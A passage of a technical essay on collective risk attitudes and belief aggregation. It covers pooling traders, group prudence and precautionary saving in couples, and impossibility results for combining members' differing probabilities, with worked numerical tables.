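Since both traders use the same rule, X₁ and X₂ have the same probabilities. The chance that both traders get a particular result is the square of the chance that a given trader does, so the score is quadratic in the probabilities, whereas an expected utility would be linear in them.

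The post compares trade A, which leaves a trader's money unchanged, with trade B, which multiplies it by either 10⁻¹⁰⁰ or 10²⁰ with equal probability. Under the mixed rule, each trader tosses their own coin to choose between A and B.

| Joint result | Logarithm of average multiple | Probability if both choose B | Probability under the mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both lose almost everything | −230.3 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
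| One loses almost everything, the other is unchanged | −0.7 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Both are unchanged | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one wins | 45.4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Both win | 46.1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |

Trade A scores 0 and trade B scores about −23.4, so the traders prefer A to B, but they prefer the mixed rule to both because it scores about 5.3. This violates independence, which requires the mixture to rank between A and B. The mixed rule scores well because it reduces the chance of joint ruin from 1/4 to 1/16, while the chance that at least one trader wins falls only from 3/4 to 7/16.

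Pooling also leads the traders to take more risk. In the post's example, a bet returns three times the stake if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. A single trader who maximises expected log wealth would stake 25% of their money. Two traders who pool their returns, with a separate coin for each, should each stake about 46%. As the number of traders grows, they come closer to maximising their average return, but a trade that could leave everyone with nothing is still infinitely bad for any finite number of traders.

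The group still maximises expected utility, since it ranks probability distributions of its total wealth by their expected logarithm. Only the rule that both traders must use to evaluate a trade violates independence. If they could coordinate, one would choose A and the other B, for a score of about 22.3. If they toss separate coins, they split this way only half the time. Once one trader's choice is fixed, the score is linear in the probabilities of the other's trade, so the other trader can evaluate that trade by expected utility.

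## Is a group of prudent people prudent?

The couple in Suen's example invested more when it faced an additional risk, although neither partner would have done so alone. This happens because of a property of utility functions that economists first studied to explain why people save.

Suppose a person with logarithmic utility earns 10 this year and will earn 10 next year, in thousands of dollars. If savings earn no interest and both years matter equally, the person has no reason to save. Now suppose that next year's income is equally likely to be 5 or 15, so it still averages 10. Marginal utility next year is then 1/5 in the bad case and 1/15 in the good one, which averages 0.133, compared with 0.1 this year. The person therefore saves about 1.12, which makes this year's marginal utility equal to next year's average. Economists call this precautionary saving.

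Risk aversion alone doesn't explain why people save more when their future income is uncertain. A person with a quadratic utility function can be risk-averse, but their marginal utility falls in a straight line. A loss therefore raises it exactly as much as an equal gain lowers it, so the risk gives them no reason to save more. As Baiardi, Magnani and Menegatti recount in *The theory of precautionary saving* (2019), Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that extra saving requires the third derivative of utility to be positive, which makes marginal utility convex. Miles Kimball named this property prudence in 1990.

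Kimball also measured its strength. Absolute prudence is

P(x) = −u‴(x)/u″(x),

which has the same form as absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, with each derivative one order higher. The precautionary premium is the certain loss of future income that would make a person save as much as the risk does. It is roughly half the variance of the risk times absolute prudence. With logarithmic utility, absolute prudence is 2/x. The person in the example has an average of 11.12 to spend next year and faces a variance of 25, so the premium is 2.25. Someone who knew they would earn 2.25 less next year would save half of that, or 1.12.

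Baiardi and colleagues also describe prudence as a preference for keeping misfortunes apart. Suppose there are two misfortunes, a fixed loss and an extra risk. A prudent person would rather have a coin toss decide which one they suffer than whether they suffer both or neither. Saving has a similar effect, because it makes the person richer in the year when they face the risk.

### How members' prudence adds up

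Suppose a group shares its income efficiently in both years, using the same fixed weights, and all its members discount the future at the same rate. The group then decides how much to save as if it were one person whose utility function is U, the group utility of money. The group has a precautionary motive if U′ is convex.

We can find its prudence from two earlier results. The group's risk tolerance t is the sum of its members' tolerances tᵢ, and member i receives a fraction fᵢ′ = tᵢ/t of an extra dollar. Differentiating t = −U′/U″ gives

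t′ = tP − 1,

and in the same way tᵢ′ = tᵢPᵢ − 1 for each member. Differentiating the sum of tolerances gives

t′ = f₁′t₁′ + … + fₙ′tₙ′.

If we replace each slope in this equation by its expression in terms of prudence, the ones cancel, because the fractions fᵢ′ add up to 1. Dividing by t then gives Suen's formula:

P = (f₁′)²P₁ + … + (fₙ′)²Pₙ.

If every member is prudent, every term in the formula is positive, so the group is prudent too. The exponential partners who shared a bet had tolerances of 1 and 3, so their absolute prudence was 1 and 1/3. They took a quarter and three quarters of the bet, so the formula gives 1/16 + 3/16 = 1/4. This matches the absolute prudence of the group utility function we found for them, −4e^(−x/4).

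Because the squares of the fractions add up to less than 1, a group's absolute prudence is always lower than that of its most prudent member. Pooling therefore tends to reduce precautionary saving. Suppose two partners have logarithmic utility and each earns 10 this year, but only one faces the even chance of 5 or 15 next year. If they kept their money separate, that partner would save 1.12 and the other nothing. If they pooled their income with equal weights, they would save 0.61 between them.

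If every member of a group has decreasing absolute risk aversion, meaning that their risk tolerance rises with wealth, then the group has it also. This is because the slope of the group's risk tolerance is a weighted average of its members' slopes, which Hara and colleagues state as a corollary of Wilson's results.

### Prudence that rises with wealth

Kimball's later work on standard risk aversion concerned background risk, a risk that people cannot avoid or insure against, such as an uncertain wage. He showed that standard risk aversion requires both absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence to decrease with wealth. When every member of a group meets both requirements, the group can fail only the second.

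As the total grows, members' shares of an extra dollar change. The fraction fᵢ′ rises for members whose tolerance rises faster than the group's, and falls for the others:

fᵢ″ = fᵢ′(tᵢ′ − t′)/t.

Differentiating the formula for group prudence and using this equation, Suen obtains

P′ = Σ(fᵢ′)³Pᵢ′ + (2/t²) Σfᵢ′(tᵢ′ − t′)².

The first sum is negative if every member's prudence decreases with wealth. The second sum is the variance of the slopes of members' tolerances, with the fractions fᵢ′ as weights. It is positive unless all the slopes are equal, so differences between members' slopes push the group's prudence upwards as the group grows richer.

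In Suen's example, the partner with exponential utility has absolute risk aversion of 0.1, and hence a constant tolerance of 10. The partner with power utility has relative risk aversion of 0.4, and hence a tolerance of 2.5 times the amount they hold. Their weights are 1.5 and 1. From Borch's condition, we can work out how they divide different totals:

| Total | Exponential partner | Power partner | Couple's absolute prudence |
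|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.112 |
| 5.05 | 4.05 | 1.00 | 0.120 |
| 8.83 | 6.83 | 2.00 | 0.122 |
| 11.45 | 8.45 | 3.00 | 0.118 |

The exponential partner's prudence is constant and the power partner's decreases, yet the couple's prudence rises at first as their total grows. At a total of 5.05, the power partner receives 20% of an extra dollar. That partner's decreasing prudence contributes −0.0112 to the slope of the couple's prudence. The difference between the slopes of the partners' risk tolerances, 0 for the exponential partner and 2.5 for the power partner, contributes 0.0128, so the net slope is 0.0016.

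Without a background risk, the couple's investment leaves it with a total of 3.48 if the asset falls and 5.72 if it rises. Suen adds a background risk that is favourable on average but makes an extra dollar slightly more valuable. Kimball's theory covers this case, yet the couple invests more when it faces the added risk.

The background risk has the same effect on expected marginal utility as a certain loss of about 0.004 if the asset falls and 0.011 if it rises. The loss is larger when the asset rises because the couple is more prudent at the higher total. This difference brings the two outcomes closer together, so the couple holds slightly more of the asset. If the couple's prudence decreased with wealth, the equivalent loss would be larger in the bad outcome, and the couple would invest less.

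The increase is only about 0.2%. Suen reports similar results for other parameters, so the effect isn't specific to these numbers, but the example gives no reason to expect large reversals.

### Why the group's tolerance bends upwards

The same variance appears in an earlier result by Hara and colleagues about the shape of the group's tolerance:

t″ = Σ(fᵢ′)²tᵢ″ + (1/t) Σfᵢ′(tᵢ′ − t′)².

If every member's tolerance is a convex function of wealth, both sums are zero or positive, so the group's tolerance is also convex. The group's tolerance may not be concave even if every member's is, because the variance can outweigh the first sum.

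Suen's couple is a borderline case. Both partners' tolerances are straight lines, so the first sum is zero and the couple's tolerance curves upwards, with its slope rising from 0.5 at a total of 5.05 to about 1.07 at a total of 11.45. If both partners' tolerances were very slightly but strictly concave, the couple's would still be convex over this range. Both partners' utility functions are in the HARA family, but the couple's is not. In general, a group of HARA members whose tolerances have different slopes behaves like an individual of a different type from any of them.

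Inequality alone can change the shape of a group's attitude to risk, even when its members have identical tastes. Hara and colleagues consider people who share one utility function with concave risk tolerance. If their weights are equal, they divide every total equally, so the slopes of their tolerances have zero variance and the group's tolerance is concave. If some have larger weights and so are richer, the slopes differ, and the group's tolerance can be convex over some range.

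Suen looked for a condition strong enough to survive aggregation. We have already met it: each member's tolerance must rise with wealth, and its square must be concave. The reason for squaring becomes clear if we multiply the equation for t″ by t and rearrange it, which gives

(t²)″ = Σfᵢ′(tᵢ²)″.

The second derivative of the group's squared tolerance is a weighted average of the second derivatives of its members' squared tolerances, with no variance term. If every member's squared tolerance is concave, the group's is too. The group's tolerance, t, is then also concave, because the square root of a positive concave function is concave. The group's prudence is (1 + t′)/t. If t is rising and concave, then as wealth increases the numerator never increases and the denominator grows. Prudence therefore decreases with wealth, as standard risk aversion requires.

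The condition excludes many familiar utility functions. Suen considers tolerances proportional to a power of wealth, which satisfy the condition only if the exponent is at most 0.5. Under constant relative risk aversion, tolerance is proportional to wealth, so the exponent is 1 and the condition fails, as we saw for members with logarithmic utility. Members with exponential utility satisfy the condition.

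### More prudent than every member

Economists often multiply absolute prudence by wealth to get relative prudence. A person with constant relative risk aversion γ has relative prudence of γ + 1. A group of such people can have higher relative prudence than any of them, even though its absolute prudence cannot exceed that of its most prudent member.

Suppose a bold partner has relative risk aversion of 0.1 and a cautious partner has 10, so their relative prudence is 1.1 and 11. The weights are such that the bold partner consumes 1% of the couple's total and the cautious partner 99%. Measured as a fraction of the total, the bold partner's tolerance is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 and the cautious partner's is 0.99/10 = 0.099. They therefore share an extra dollar almost equally, with 50.3% for the bold partner and 49.7% for the cautious one. The couple's relative prudence is

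0.503² × 1.1/0.01 + 0.497² × 11/0.99 ≈ 27.8 + 2.7 ≈ 30.5.

If the couple's total wealth is 100, the bold partner has 1 and an absolute prudence of 1.1, while the cautious partner has 99 and an absolute prudence of 0.11. The couple's absolute prudence of 0.305 lies between the two. Its relative prudence is so high because we multiply absolute prudence by wealth, which is 100 for the couple but only 1 for the bold partner.

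The high figure reflects an abrupt change in the couple's attitude to risk around this total:

| Total | Bold partner | Cautious partner | Couple's relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 8.8 | 101.2 | 1.1 |

When the couple has 90, the bold partner has almost nothing and cannot absorb further losses, so the couple is as risk-averse as the cautious partner. When the couple has 110, the bold partner takes most of any further gain or loss. The couple's marginal utility therefore falls steeply as its total rises to 100, then more slowly. If the couple has 100 and faces equal chances of winning or losing 1, it saves as if it were certain to lose about 0.15. The cautious partner alone with 100 would save as if certain to lose 0.055, and the bold partner alone with 100 as if certain to lose 0.0055.

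An observer who assumed that the couple had constant relative risk aversion would badly underestimate its saving. Even if they correctly measured its relative risk aversion at 100 as about 5, they would infer a relative prudence of about 6 instead of 30.5. Hara and colleagues point out that economists make this kind of mistake when they describe an economy by one consumer with constant relative risk aversion. Such a model understates the precautionary motive, so it predicts interest rates on safe assets that are too high.

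High relative prudence can also reverse a group's response to an uncertain return on its savings. Baiardi and colleagues explain that this risk makes people want more wealth in the period when they face it, but that saving more exposes more money to it. For someone who will live entirely on their savings, the first effect is stronger only if relative prudence is above 2, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz found in 1971.

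Suppose two partners have relative risk aversion of 0.1 and 0.9, so their relative prudence is 1.1 and 1.9. On their own, each would save less if the return became uncertain. But if they divide their savings so that the less risk-averse partner gets 10%, their joint relative prudence is about 3.3, and a small uncertainty about the return would make the couple save more.

### Couples who share more evenly

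These cases depend on a lopsided division. If the partners with relative risk aversion of 0.1 and 10 each consumed half of the total, the bold partner would bear 99% of any small risk, and the couple's relative prudence would be only about 2.2. For more moderate differences and equal consumption, the formula gives the following values:

| Partners' relative risk aversion | Partners' relative prudence | Couple's relative prudence |
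|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 6 and 6 | 6.0 |
| 4 and 6 | 5 and 7 | 5.8 |
| 3 and 7 | 4 and 8 | 5.4 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 and 9 | 4.6 |

The average risk aversion is 5 in every row, but couples whose partners differ more in risk aversion are less prudent, because the bolder partner carries more of the risk. Simulations in *Intra-Household Risk Sharing in Collective Portfolio Choice Models* (Inkmann, Michaelides and Zhang, 2026) follow the same pattern. The simulated couples earn uncertain wages until age 65 and decide each year how much to consume and how to divide their savings between stocks and a safe asset. The partners have fixed, equal weights and share consumption efficiently.

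When Inkmann and colleagues doubled the volatility of earnings, the couples saved more, though couples whose partners had relative risk aversion of 2 and 8 increased their savings less than those with 3 and 7. The average share of wealth in stocks also fell, from 87% to 78% for the 2-and-8 couples and from 77% to 67% for the 3-and-7 couples. These averages do not show the reversal in Suen's example. Background risk made the couples more cautious, as it would an individual with standard risk aversion.

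Inkmann and colleagues also used their simulations to test how well a single person could represent a couple. For partners with relative risk aversion of 2 and 8, they gave the individual a relative risk aversion of 3.2, the harmonic mean of the two. When earnings were less risky, the individual's average share of wealth in stocks over a lifetime was within about 1 percentage point of the couple's. When earnings were riskier, the average was still close, but the shares differed at particular ages. At age 60, the individual held 72% in stocks and the couple 65%.

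The mismatch arises because the couple's risk aversion depends on how the partners divide consumption. Early in life, when a bad year for earnings can force the couple to consume less, the cautious partner has a larger share, which makes the couple more risk-averse. Once the couple has accumulated wealth, the bold partner's share rises and the couple becomes less risk-averse. An individual with constant relative risk aversion does not change in this way.

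All this assumes that partners keep to their agreement. Inkmann and colleagues cite a model by Andrew Hertzberg in which partners who cannot commit consume too much at the expense of their shared savings. Two prudent people might then save too little together for reasons unrelated to the shape of their utility functions.

### Which increases in risk make a couple save more?

Risk can increase in several ways, and prudence determines the effect of only some of them. Economists classify these increases by order. A first-order increase makes lower incomes more likely. A second-order increase spreads incomes out without changing their average. A third-order increase leaves the average and variance unchanged but shifts the risk towards rare, large losses.

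A first-order increase raises saving as long as marginal utility falls with wealth. A second-order increase does so only if the person is prudent, and a third-order increase only if the fourth derivative of utility is negative, a property Kimball called temperance.

Earlier work seemed to show that two-earner couples have a precautionary motive only under very stringent conditions. In response, *Risk and Saving in Two-Person Households* (Apps, Andrienko and Rees, 2012) showed that standard assumptions about the partners are enough to establish this motive for first- and second-order increases in risk, but not for higher orders. The published version, *Risk and Precautionary Saving in Two-Person Households* (Apps, Andrienko and Rees, 2014), therefore stresses that the inference from individuals to couples needs strong assumptions about the type of risk change.

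The results for the first two orders follow from what we have already seen, since the group's marginal utility is decreasing and convex if its members' are. Temperance is different. As Suen notes, Apps and colleagues show that a group's fourth derivative need not be negative even if all its members' are. The partners with relative risk aversion of 0.1 and 10 provide an example. With the same weights as before, suppose they have a total of 96.6 and face one of two risks:

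| Risk | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Rare gain | 75% chance of losing 0.4 | 25% chance of gaining 1.2 |
| Rare loss | 75% chance of gaining 0.4 | 25% chance of losing 1.2 |

Both risks have an average of zero and a variance of 0.48. Either partner alone, with the same 96.6, would save more when facing the rare loss than when facing the rare gain. The couple would save less, because its expected marginal utility is about 0.02% lower with the rare loss.

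This happens because the bold partner starts to share the risk over this range of totals, bearing about 2% of a small gain or loss at 95.4 and about 19% at 97.8. The couple's marginal utility curve therefore bends more sharply near the top of the range than near the bottom, whereas each partner's own curve flattens steadily. Again, the effect is tiny and requires partners with very different attitudes to risk.

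### When a bolder member makes the group more cautious

Mazzocco's *Saving, Risk Sharing, and Preferences for Risk* (2004) was among the first papers to study household saving as the efficient decision of several people instead of one. In Inkmann and colleagues' summary of the result, a single person can reproduce a couple's saving if the partners form a HARA group and have the same beliefs and discount factors.

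When partners do not meet this condition, making one of them more tolerant of risk can make the couple less tolerant. *Collective risk aversion* (Jouini, Napp and Nocetti, 2013) showed that such a change can raise the group's tolerance at some levels of total wealth and lower it at others. The group's tolerance is still the sum of its members' tolerances, but each member's tolerance depends on how much they hold, and changing one member's utility function also changes the efficient division.

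Suppose the brother has logarithmic utility and the sister has constant relative risk aversion. We scale their utility functions so that an extra dollar adds the same utility for both when each has $100,000, and we give them equal weights. The sister's relative risk tolerance is the reciprocal of her relative risk aversion.

| Sister's relative risk tolerance | Her share of $20,000 | The pair's risk tolerance | Her share of $300,000 | The pair's risk tolerance |
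|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 | $2,900 | $22,900 | $169,700 | $469,700 |
| 4 | $200 | $20,500 | $183,600 | $850,800 |

With $300,000 to divide, a bolder sister always makes the pair bolder. With $20,000, raising her relative tolerance from 1 to 2 increases the pair's tolerance, but raising hers further to 4 reduces the pair's. A bolder person's marginal utility rises less steeply as they become poorer, so when money is short, more of it goes to her brother. By the last row she has so little that her tolerance hardly affects the pair's. *Collective risk aversion* shows that when two members have constant relative risk aversion and one becomes more tolerant, the group's tolerance either keeps rising or rises and then falls.

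The result depends on what we hold fixed when the sister's preferences change. We fixed the weights, but if we had fixed the current division of the $20,000 instead, an increase in her risk tolerance would always raise the pair's tolerance at that total. Fixed weights make sense only relative to a scale for her utility, and we chose the one on which a dollar is worth the same to both siblings when each has $100,000. If we had matched them at $10,000 each, they would split the $20,000 equally whatever her risk tolerance, and the fall in the last row would disappear.

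*Fair Utilitarianism* credits Mazzocco, as well as Jouini and colleagues, with the finding that more risk-averse members need not make a group more risk-averse. It proposes using a poverty line to choose the scale. With constant relative risk aversion, a group that uses this scale does become more risk-averse when its members do, at least over some range of incomes. The scale thus affects how much each member receives and also determines whether we can predict a change in the group's attitude to risk from a change in one member's.

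## What if members disagree about probabilities, or discount the future differently?

So far we have assumed that the members of a group agree about probabilities. Both Harsanyi's theorem and the group utility of money rely on this assumption.

Suppose one person thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and a second thinks it is 0.2. They consider a bet that moves one unit of utility from the second to the first if it rains, and from the first to the second if it stays dry.

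| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Probability of rain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second member | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Group with equal weights | 0 | 0 | any | 0 |

Both members want the bet, so weak Pareto requires the group to prefer it to no bet. But a group that adds their utilities with equal weights and uses a single probability of rain values the bet at zero, whatever that probability is.

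### Why one member's beliefs must prevail

Unequal weights would let the group accept this bet, but they do not solve the general problem. Suppose the group and each of its members maximise expected utility, each using their own probabilities. Suppose also that Pareto indifference holds and that the group is not indifferent between all options. If we can mix options with a coin whose odds nobody disputes, the proof of Harsanyi's theorem still works, so the group's expected utility is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with that member's own probabilities.

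Now change what happens if it rains, and leave the dry outcomes alone. Let the change raise the first member's utility in the rain by d₁ and the second's by d₂. With weights a₁ and a₂, the group gains a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ if it rains. If the group's probability of rain is p, its expected gain is p(a₁d₁ + a₂d₂). But the weighted sum of the members' expected gains is 0.8a₁d₁ + 0.2a₂d₂. The two must be equal, so

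a₁(p − 0.8)d₁ + a₂(p − 0.2)d₂ = 0.

If some change affects only the first member, either p is 0.8 or a₁ is zero. If another change affects only the second member, either p is 0.2 or a₂ is zero. Since p cannot be both 0.8 and 0.2, one member has no weight, and the group uses the other's probabilities.

Besides the bet, the argument needs outcomes in which the members' interests are not exactly opposed. In the bet, one member's gain always equals the other's loss. If the bet's outcomes were the only ones possible, the group could have weights of 5 and 1 and put the chance of rain at 0.95.

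In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin considers two members whose probabilities differ and whose utility functions are not rescaled versions of each other or of each other's negatives. Under weak Pareto or Pareto preference, the group must copy one member's ranking. Under Pareto indifference alone, it may also reverse that ranking. The group cannot satisfy strong Pareto, because that requires both members' weights to be positive. In larger groups where each member's utility can vary while the others' stay fixed, every member with a nonzero weight must share the group's probabilities. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, had already reached similar conclusions without assuming a coin whose odds all members agree on.

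In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied procedures that derive the group's probabilities from the members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from the members' utilities alone. They required the group to adopt any probabilities that all members share, and never to choose an option when another would be better for everyone. They proved that such a procedure always takes the group's probabilities from a single member.

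The group can avoid the impossibility by letting its utility depend on the weather. It can then add up the members' expected utilities, which gives 1.2 for the bet. If it rains, the first member's gain counts at 0.8 and the second's loss at 0.2. If it stays dry, the first member's loss counts at 0.2 and the second's gain at 0.8. The group therefore gives more weight to whoever thought the actual weather more likely. This satisfies strong Pareto, but Mongin considers it too easy. If utility can depend on the state of the world without restriction, we can no longer infer a group's beliefs from its choices. Adding conditions that determine its beliefs brings back versions of the impossibility.

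### Does agreement for opposite reasons count?

Pareto is the other obvious premise to question. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that a shared preference does not by itself give an observer a reason to adopt it. The observer must also consider the members' reasons. In our example, the first member wants the bet because rain is likely and the second because it is unlikely, and nobody can accept both reasons. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. The argument holds even if both members are rational.

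Mongin separates this question from political consent. Citizens' unanimous decision may be legitimate because they made it, even if they voted strategically and preferred something else. So one can let the two people bet and still deny that their agreement makes the bet good for the group.

A practical objection is that we may be unable to tell which agreements are spurious. Suppose the bet is for money, and the first person runs an open-air café while the second sells umbrellas. Both might think rain has a probability of 0.5, but an extra dollar could be worth four times as much to the café owner when it rains, and four times as much to the umbrella seller when it is dry. They would still accept the bet, but as insurance. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that choices do not fully reveal beliefs if the value of money can depend on the outcome in this way. Some people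 conclude that we should be more careful with Pareto conditions, and others that we should keep them in full and stop talking about spurious agreement. The second conclusion seems too strong, because we can also learn what people believe from other evidence, such as what they say about the weather.

### Averaging beliefs

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) illustrates spurious unanimity with two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, −5 to losing and 0 to not fighting. If each is 85% sure he will win, the duel has an expected utility of 0.1 for each. But one of them has to lose, so the average of their utilities is −2 whoever wins.

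Gilboa and colleagues therefore restrict Pareto indifference to options whose outcomes depend only on events to which all members assign the same probability. They prove that the group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. The weights need not be positive.

The result about utilities is Harsanyi's theorem again. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition never applies to events members disagree about. To see why it holds, suppose both members give an event a probability of one half. They are indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must therefore be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event a probability of one half.

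Now suppose the first member assigns probability 0.8 to each of two events, A and B, and the second assigns 0.2 to each. Gilboa and colleagues assume we can divide events as finely as we like. This guarantees a third event whose probability is halfway between those of A and "not B", for each member and for the group. Both members give this third event probability one half, so the group does too, which is possible only if the group finds A and B equally likely. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the members' probabilities for it. The convex-range argument we used for utilities then shows that the group's probability is a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

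In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) shows how far an average can depart from what members think. Option f leads to outcome a in one state and b in the other, while option g always leads to c.

| | Probability of first state | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c | Value of f | Value of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bill | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
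| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.85 |

Ann is indifferent between f and g, and Bill prefers f, but the group that averages their beliefs and utilities strongly prefers g. Each of them values f as much as they do only because they expect their own favourite outcome.

Brandl also derives the weights: the group weights all members' beliefs equally and combines their utilities by relative utilitarianism. The main condition applies when someone joins a group that is indifferent between two options. If the newcomer's beliefs differ from the group's only in ways that do not matter for these options, the newcomer's preference must break the tie. Another condition keeps the group's ranking the same when members change their minds only about redundant options. The remaining conditions include equal treatment of members and a ban on anyone imposing their beliefs on the group.

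### What happens when the group learns something?

Averages of this kind conflict with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Under this rule, when we learn that some states are impossible, we drop them and scale up the probabilities of the others in proportion. Dietrich gives a version of the duel in which the second gentleman does not mind losing, so his utility is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. He may be the weaker man, the stronger man or the man with the better weapon, and he wins in the last two cases. Both men then learn that he does not have the better weapon.

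| | First man stronger | Second man stronger | Second man better armed | Value of duel before the news | Value after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group, ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group, geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.01 |

With the ordinary average, the group initially thinks the first man is five times as likely as the second to be stronger. By Bayes' rule, the news should not change this ratio, and the duel should then be worth 0.08. But if the group averages the men's revised beliefs, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the duel is worth −0.19. So a group that planned to allow the duel if this news arrived would change its mind when it did.

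A geometric average avoids this. For two members with equal weight, we multiply their probabilities for each state, take the square root and rescale the results so they add up to 1. The men's ratios are 17 and 1, so the group's ratio is √17, or about 4.1, both before and after the news.

Dietrich proves that, when members' utilities stay fixed, only rules that take a geometric average of members' probabilities and a weighted sum of their utilities meet three conditions, except in the special case of two states. The group must revise its preferences by Bayes' rule, its preferences must change continuously with its members' preferences, and it must satisfy Pareto indifference whenever members agree about every probability. The geometric average may give members unequal weights.

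The last condition is weaker than the one Gilboa and colleagues use, and Dietrich argues that theirs still allows some spurious agreement. For example, people might all believe that Brexit harms the British economy, some because they think government advisers said so and were right, others because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a related problem, in which members agree about a probability only because they have different private information.

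Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. One member knows that it isn't in the first box, and the other knows that it isn't in the third. Each gives the middle box a probability of one half, so their ordinary average is also one half. Together, though, they know that the prize is in the middle box. The geometric average gives that box a probability of one, because it gives zero to any state that a member with positive weight has ruled out. This helps here, but if a member ruled out a state by mistake, the group would have to rule it out too.

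Another drawback of geometric averages is that, unlike ordinary averages, they depend on how finely we divide the states. In the duel, the first man's probability of winning is 0.504 with three states but exactly 0.5 if we merge the two in which he loses.

### Members who dislike unknown probabilities

Some people have a range of probabilities instead of precise ones, and judge an option by its lowest expected utility over that range. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* proposes that a group whose members disagree should choose this way. But if the members themselves choose this way, combining their preferences becomes harder, even if they all have the same range of probabilities.

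Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, give an example that we can adapt to the two friends with one concert ticket. An event that nobody knows anything about decides who goes. Each friend judges this option by its worst case, in which the other gets the ticket, and so values it at 0. A group that gives each friend's valuation a weight of one half must also value it at 0. But the group values sending either friend for certain at 0.5, so it ranks the option below both of its possible results. A group that judged options by their worst case, as the friends do, would value this one at 0.5. The two valuations agree only if one friend has all the weight.

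Gajdos and colleagues prove that, under weak Pareto and with sufficiently varied preferences, a member who is not neutral towards unknown probabilities either dictates the group's ranking or has no influence on it. Restricting Pareto to shared beliefs does not avoid this result, because the friends already share theirs. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) extends the impossibility to a wider class of preferences. Under strong Pareto and with sufficiently varied tastes, the group's preferences can belong to this class only if all members maximise expected utility with the same probabilities.

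### Sharing money when beliefs differ

A group that divides money has an option that we have not yet considered, because its members can bet with each other. Efficient sharing now requires

a₁p₁u₁′(x₁) = a₂p₂u₂′(x₂)

in every state, where p₁ and p₂ are the members' probabilities for that state. Members receive more in states that they think relatively likely, so their shares no longer depend only on the total.

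Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, works out what such a group appears to believe. Compare two states with the same total. Suppose member i thinks the second state is gᵢ per cent more likely than the first, where gᵢ is small, and let g be the percentage by which an extra dollar is worth more to the group in the second state. Member i's share then rises in proportion to tᵢ(gᵢ − g), where tᵢ is the member's risk tolerance. These changes must add up to zero, because the total is the same, so

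g = (t₁g₁ + … + tₙgₙ)/(t₁ + … + tₙ).

The group's beliefs are therefore closest to those of its most risk-tolerant members, who bear most of the risk. But risk tolerance usually depends on wealth, so the group's beliefs do too.

Suppose one partner has logarithmic utility and puts the chance of rain at 0.8, while the other has relative risk aversion of 2 and puts it at 0.2. Their weights would lead them to split a total of 2 equally if they agreed on the chance of rain. We can infer the group's probability of rain from the rate at which the group would trade a little money if it rains for a little if it stays dry, starting from the same total in both cases.

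| Total | First partner's share if it rains | First partner's share if it stays dry | Group's probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 17.89 | 12.83 | 0.74 |

As the partners grow richer, the first partner takes on more of the risk and the group's probability moves towards that partner's, so no single probability describes the group at every level of wealth. We could say instead that the group's utility function depends on the weather, but Mongin found this solution too easy.

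Gollier shows that the influence of each member's beliefs is independent of wealth only in a HARA group, where members' risk tolerances are linear with the same slope. Suppose that in one such group, the exponential partners with tolerances of 1 and 3, the first puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and the second at 0.2. Their odds are 4 and 1/4. The group's odds are the geometric average of these, with weights of a quarter and three quarters, which gives odds of 1/2, or a probability of one third. With logarithmic utility, the group's probability is an ordinary weighted average of the members' probabilities.

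Such a group has one probability and one utility function even though its members disagree. This is consistent with the impossibility results because they concern rankings of complete outcomes, while this group ranks only totals. Its members adjust their shares by betting with each other. Anyone who gives little weight to spurious unanimity will doubt whether members really gain from those bets.

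Disagreement can also change how much risk a group takes. Gollier finds that if members have the same constant relative risk aversion, and it is above 1, disagreement about the probability of a state lowers the group's probability for it relative to the members' average. Investors who disagree mainly about the chance of a boom therefore require a higher return to hold shares. In one of Gollier's simulations, such disagreement made the extra return on shares four times as large. Disagreement about the chance of a crash had the opposite effect.

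Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected Wilson by showing that linear sharing rules are sufficient, but not necessary, for a group whose members have different beliefs to act as one individual. For example, two members with the same beliefs might divide money by a nonlinear rule and yet together behave like one person with exponential utility. If they joined a third member who has exponential utility and different beliefs, all three could still act as one individual, but not if the first two began to disagree about probabilities. Linear rules are necessary if the group must act as one individual whatever its members believe.

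### Members who discount the future differently

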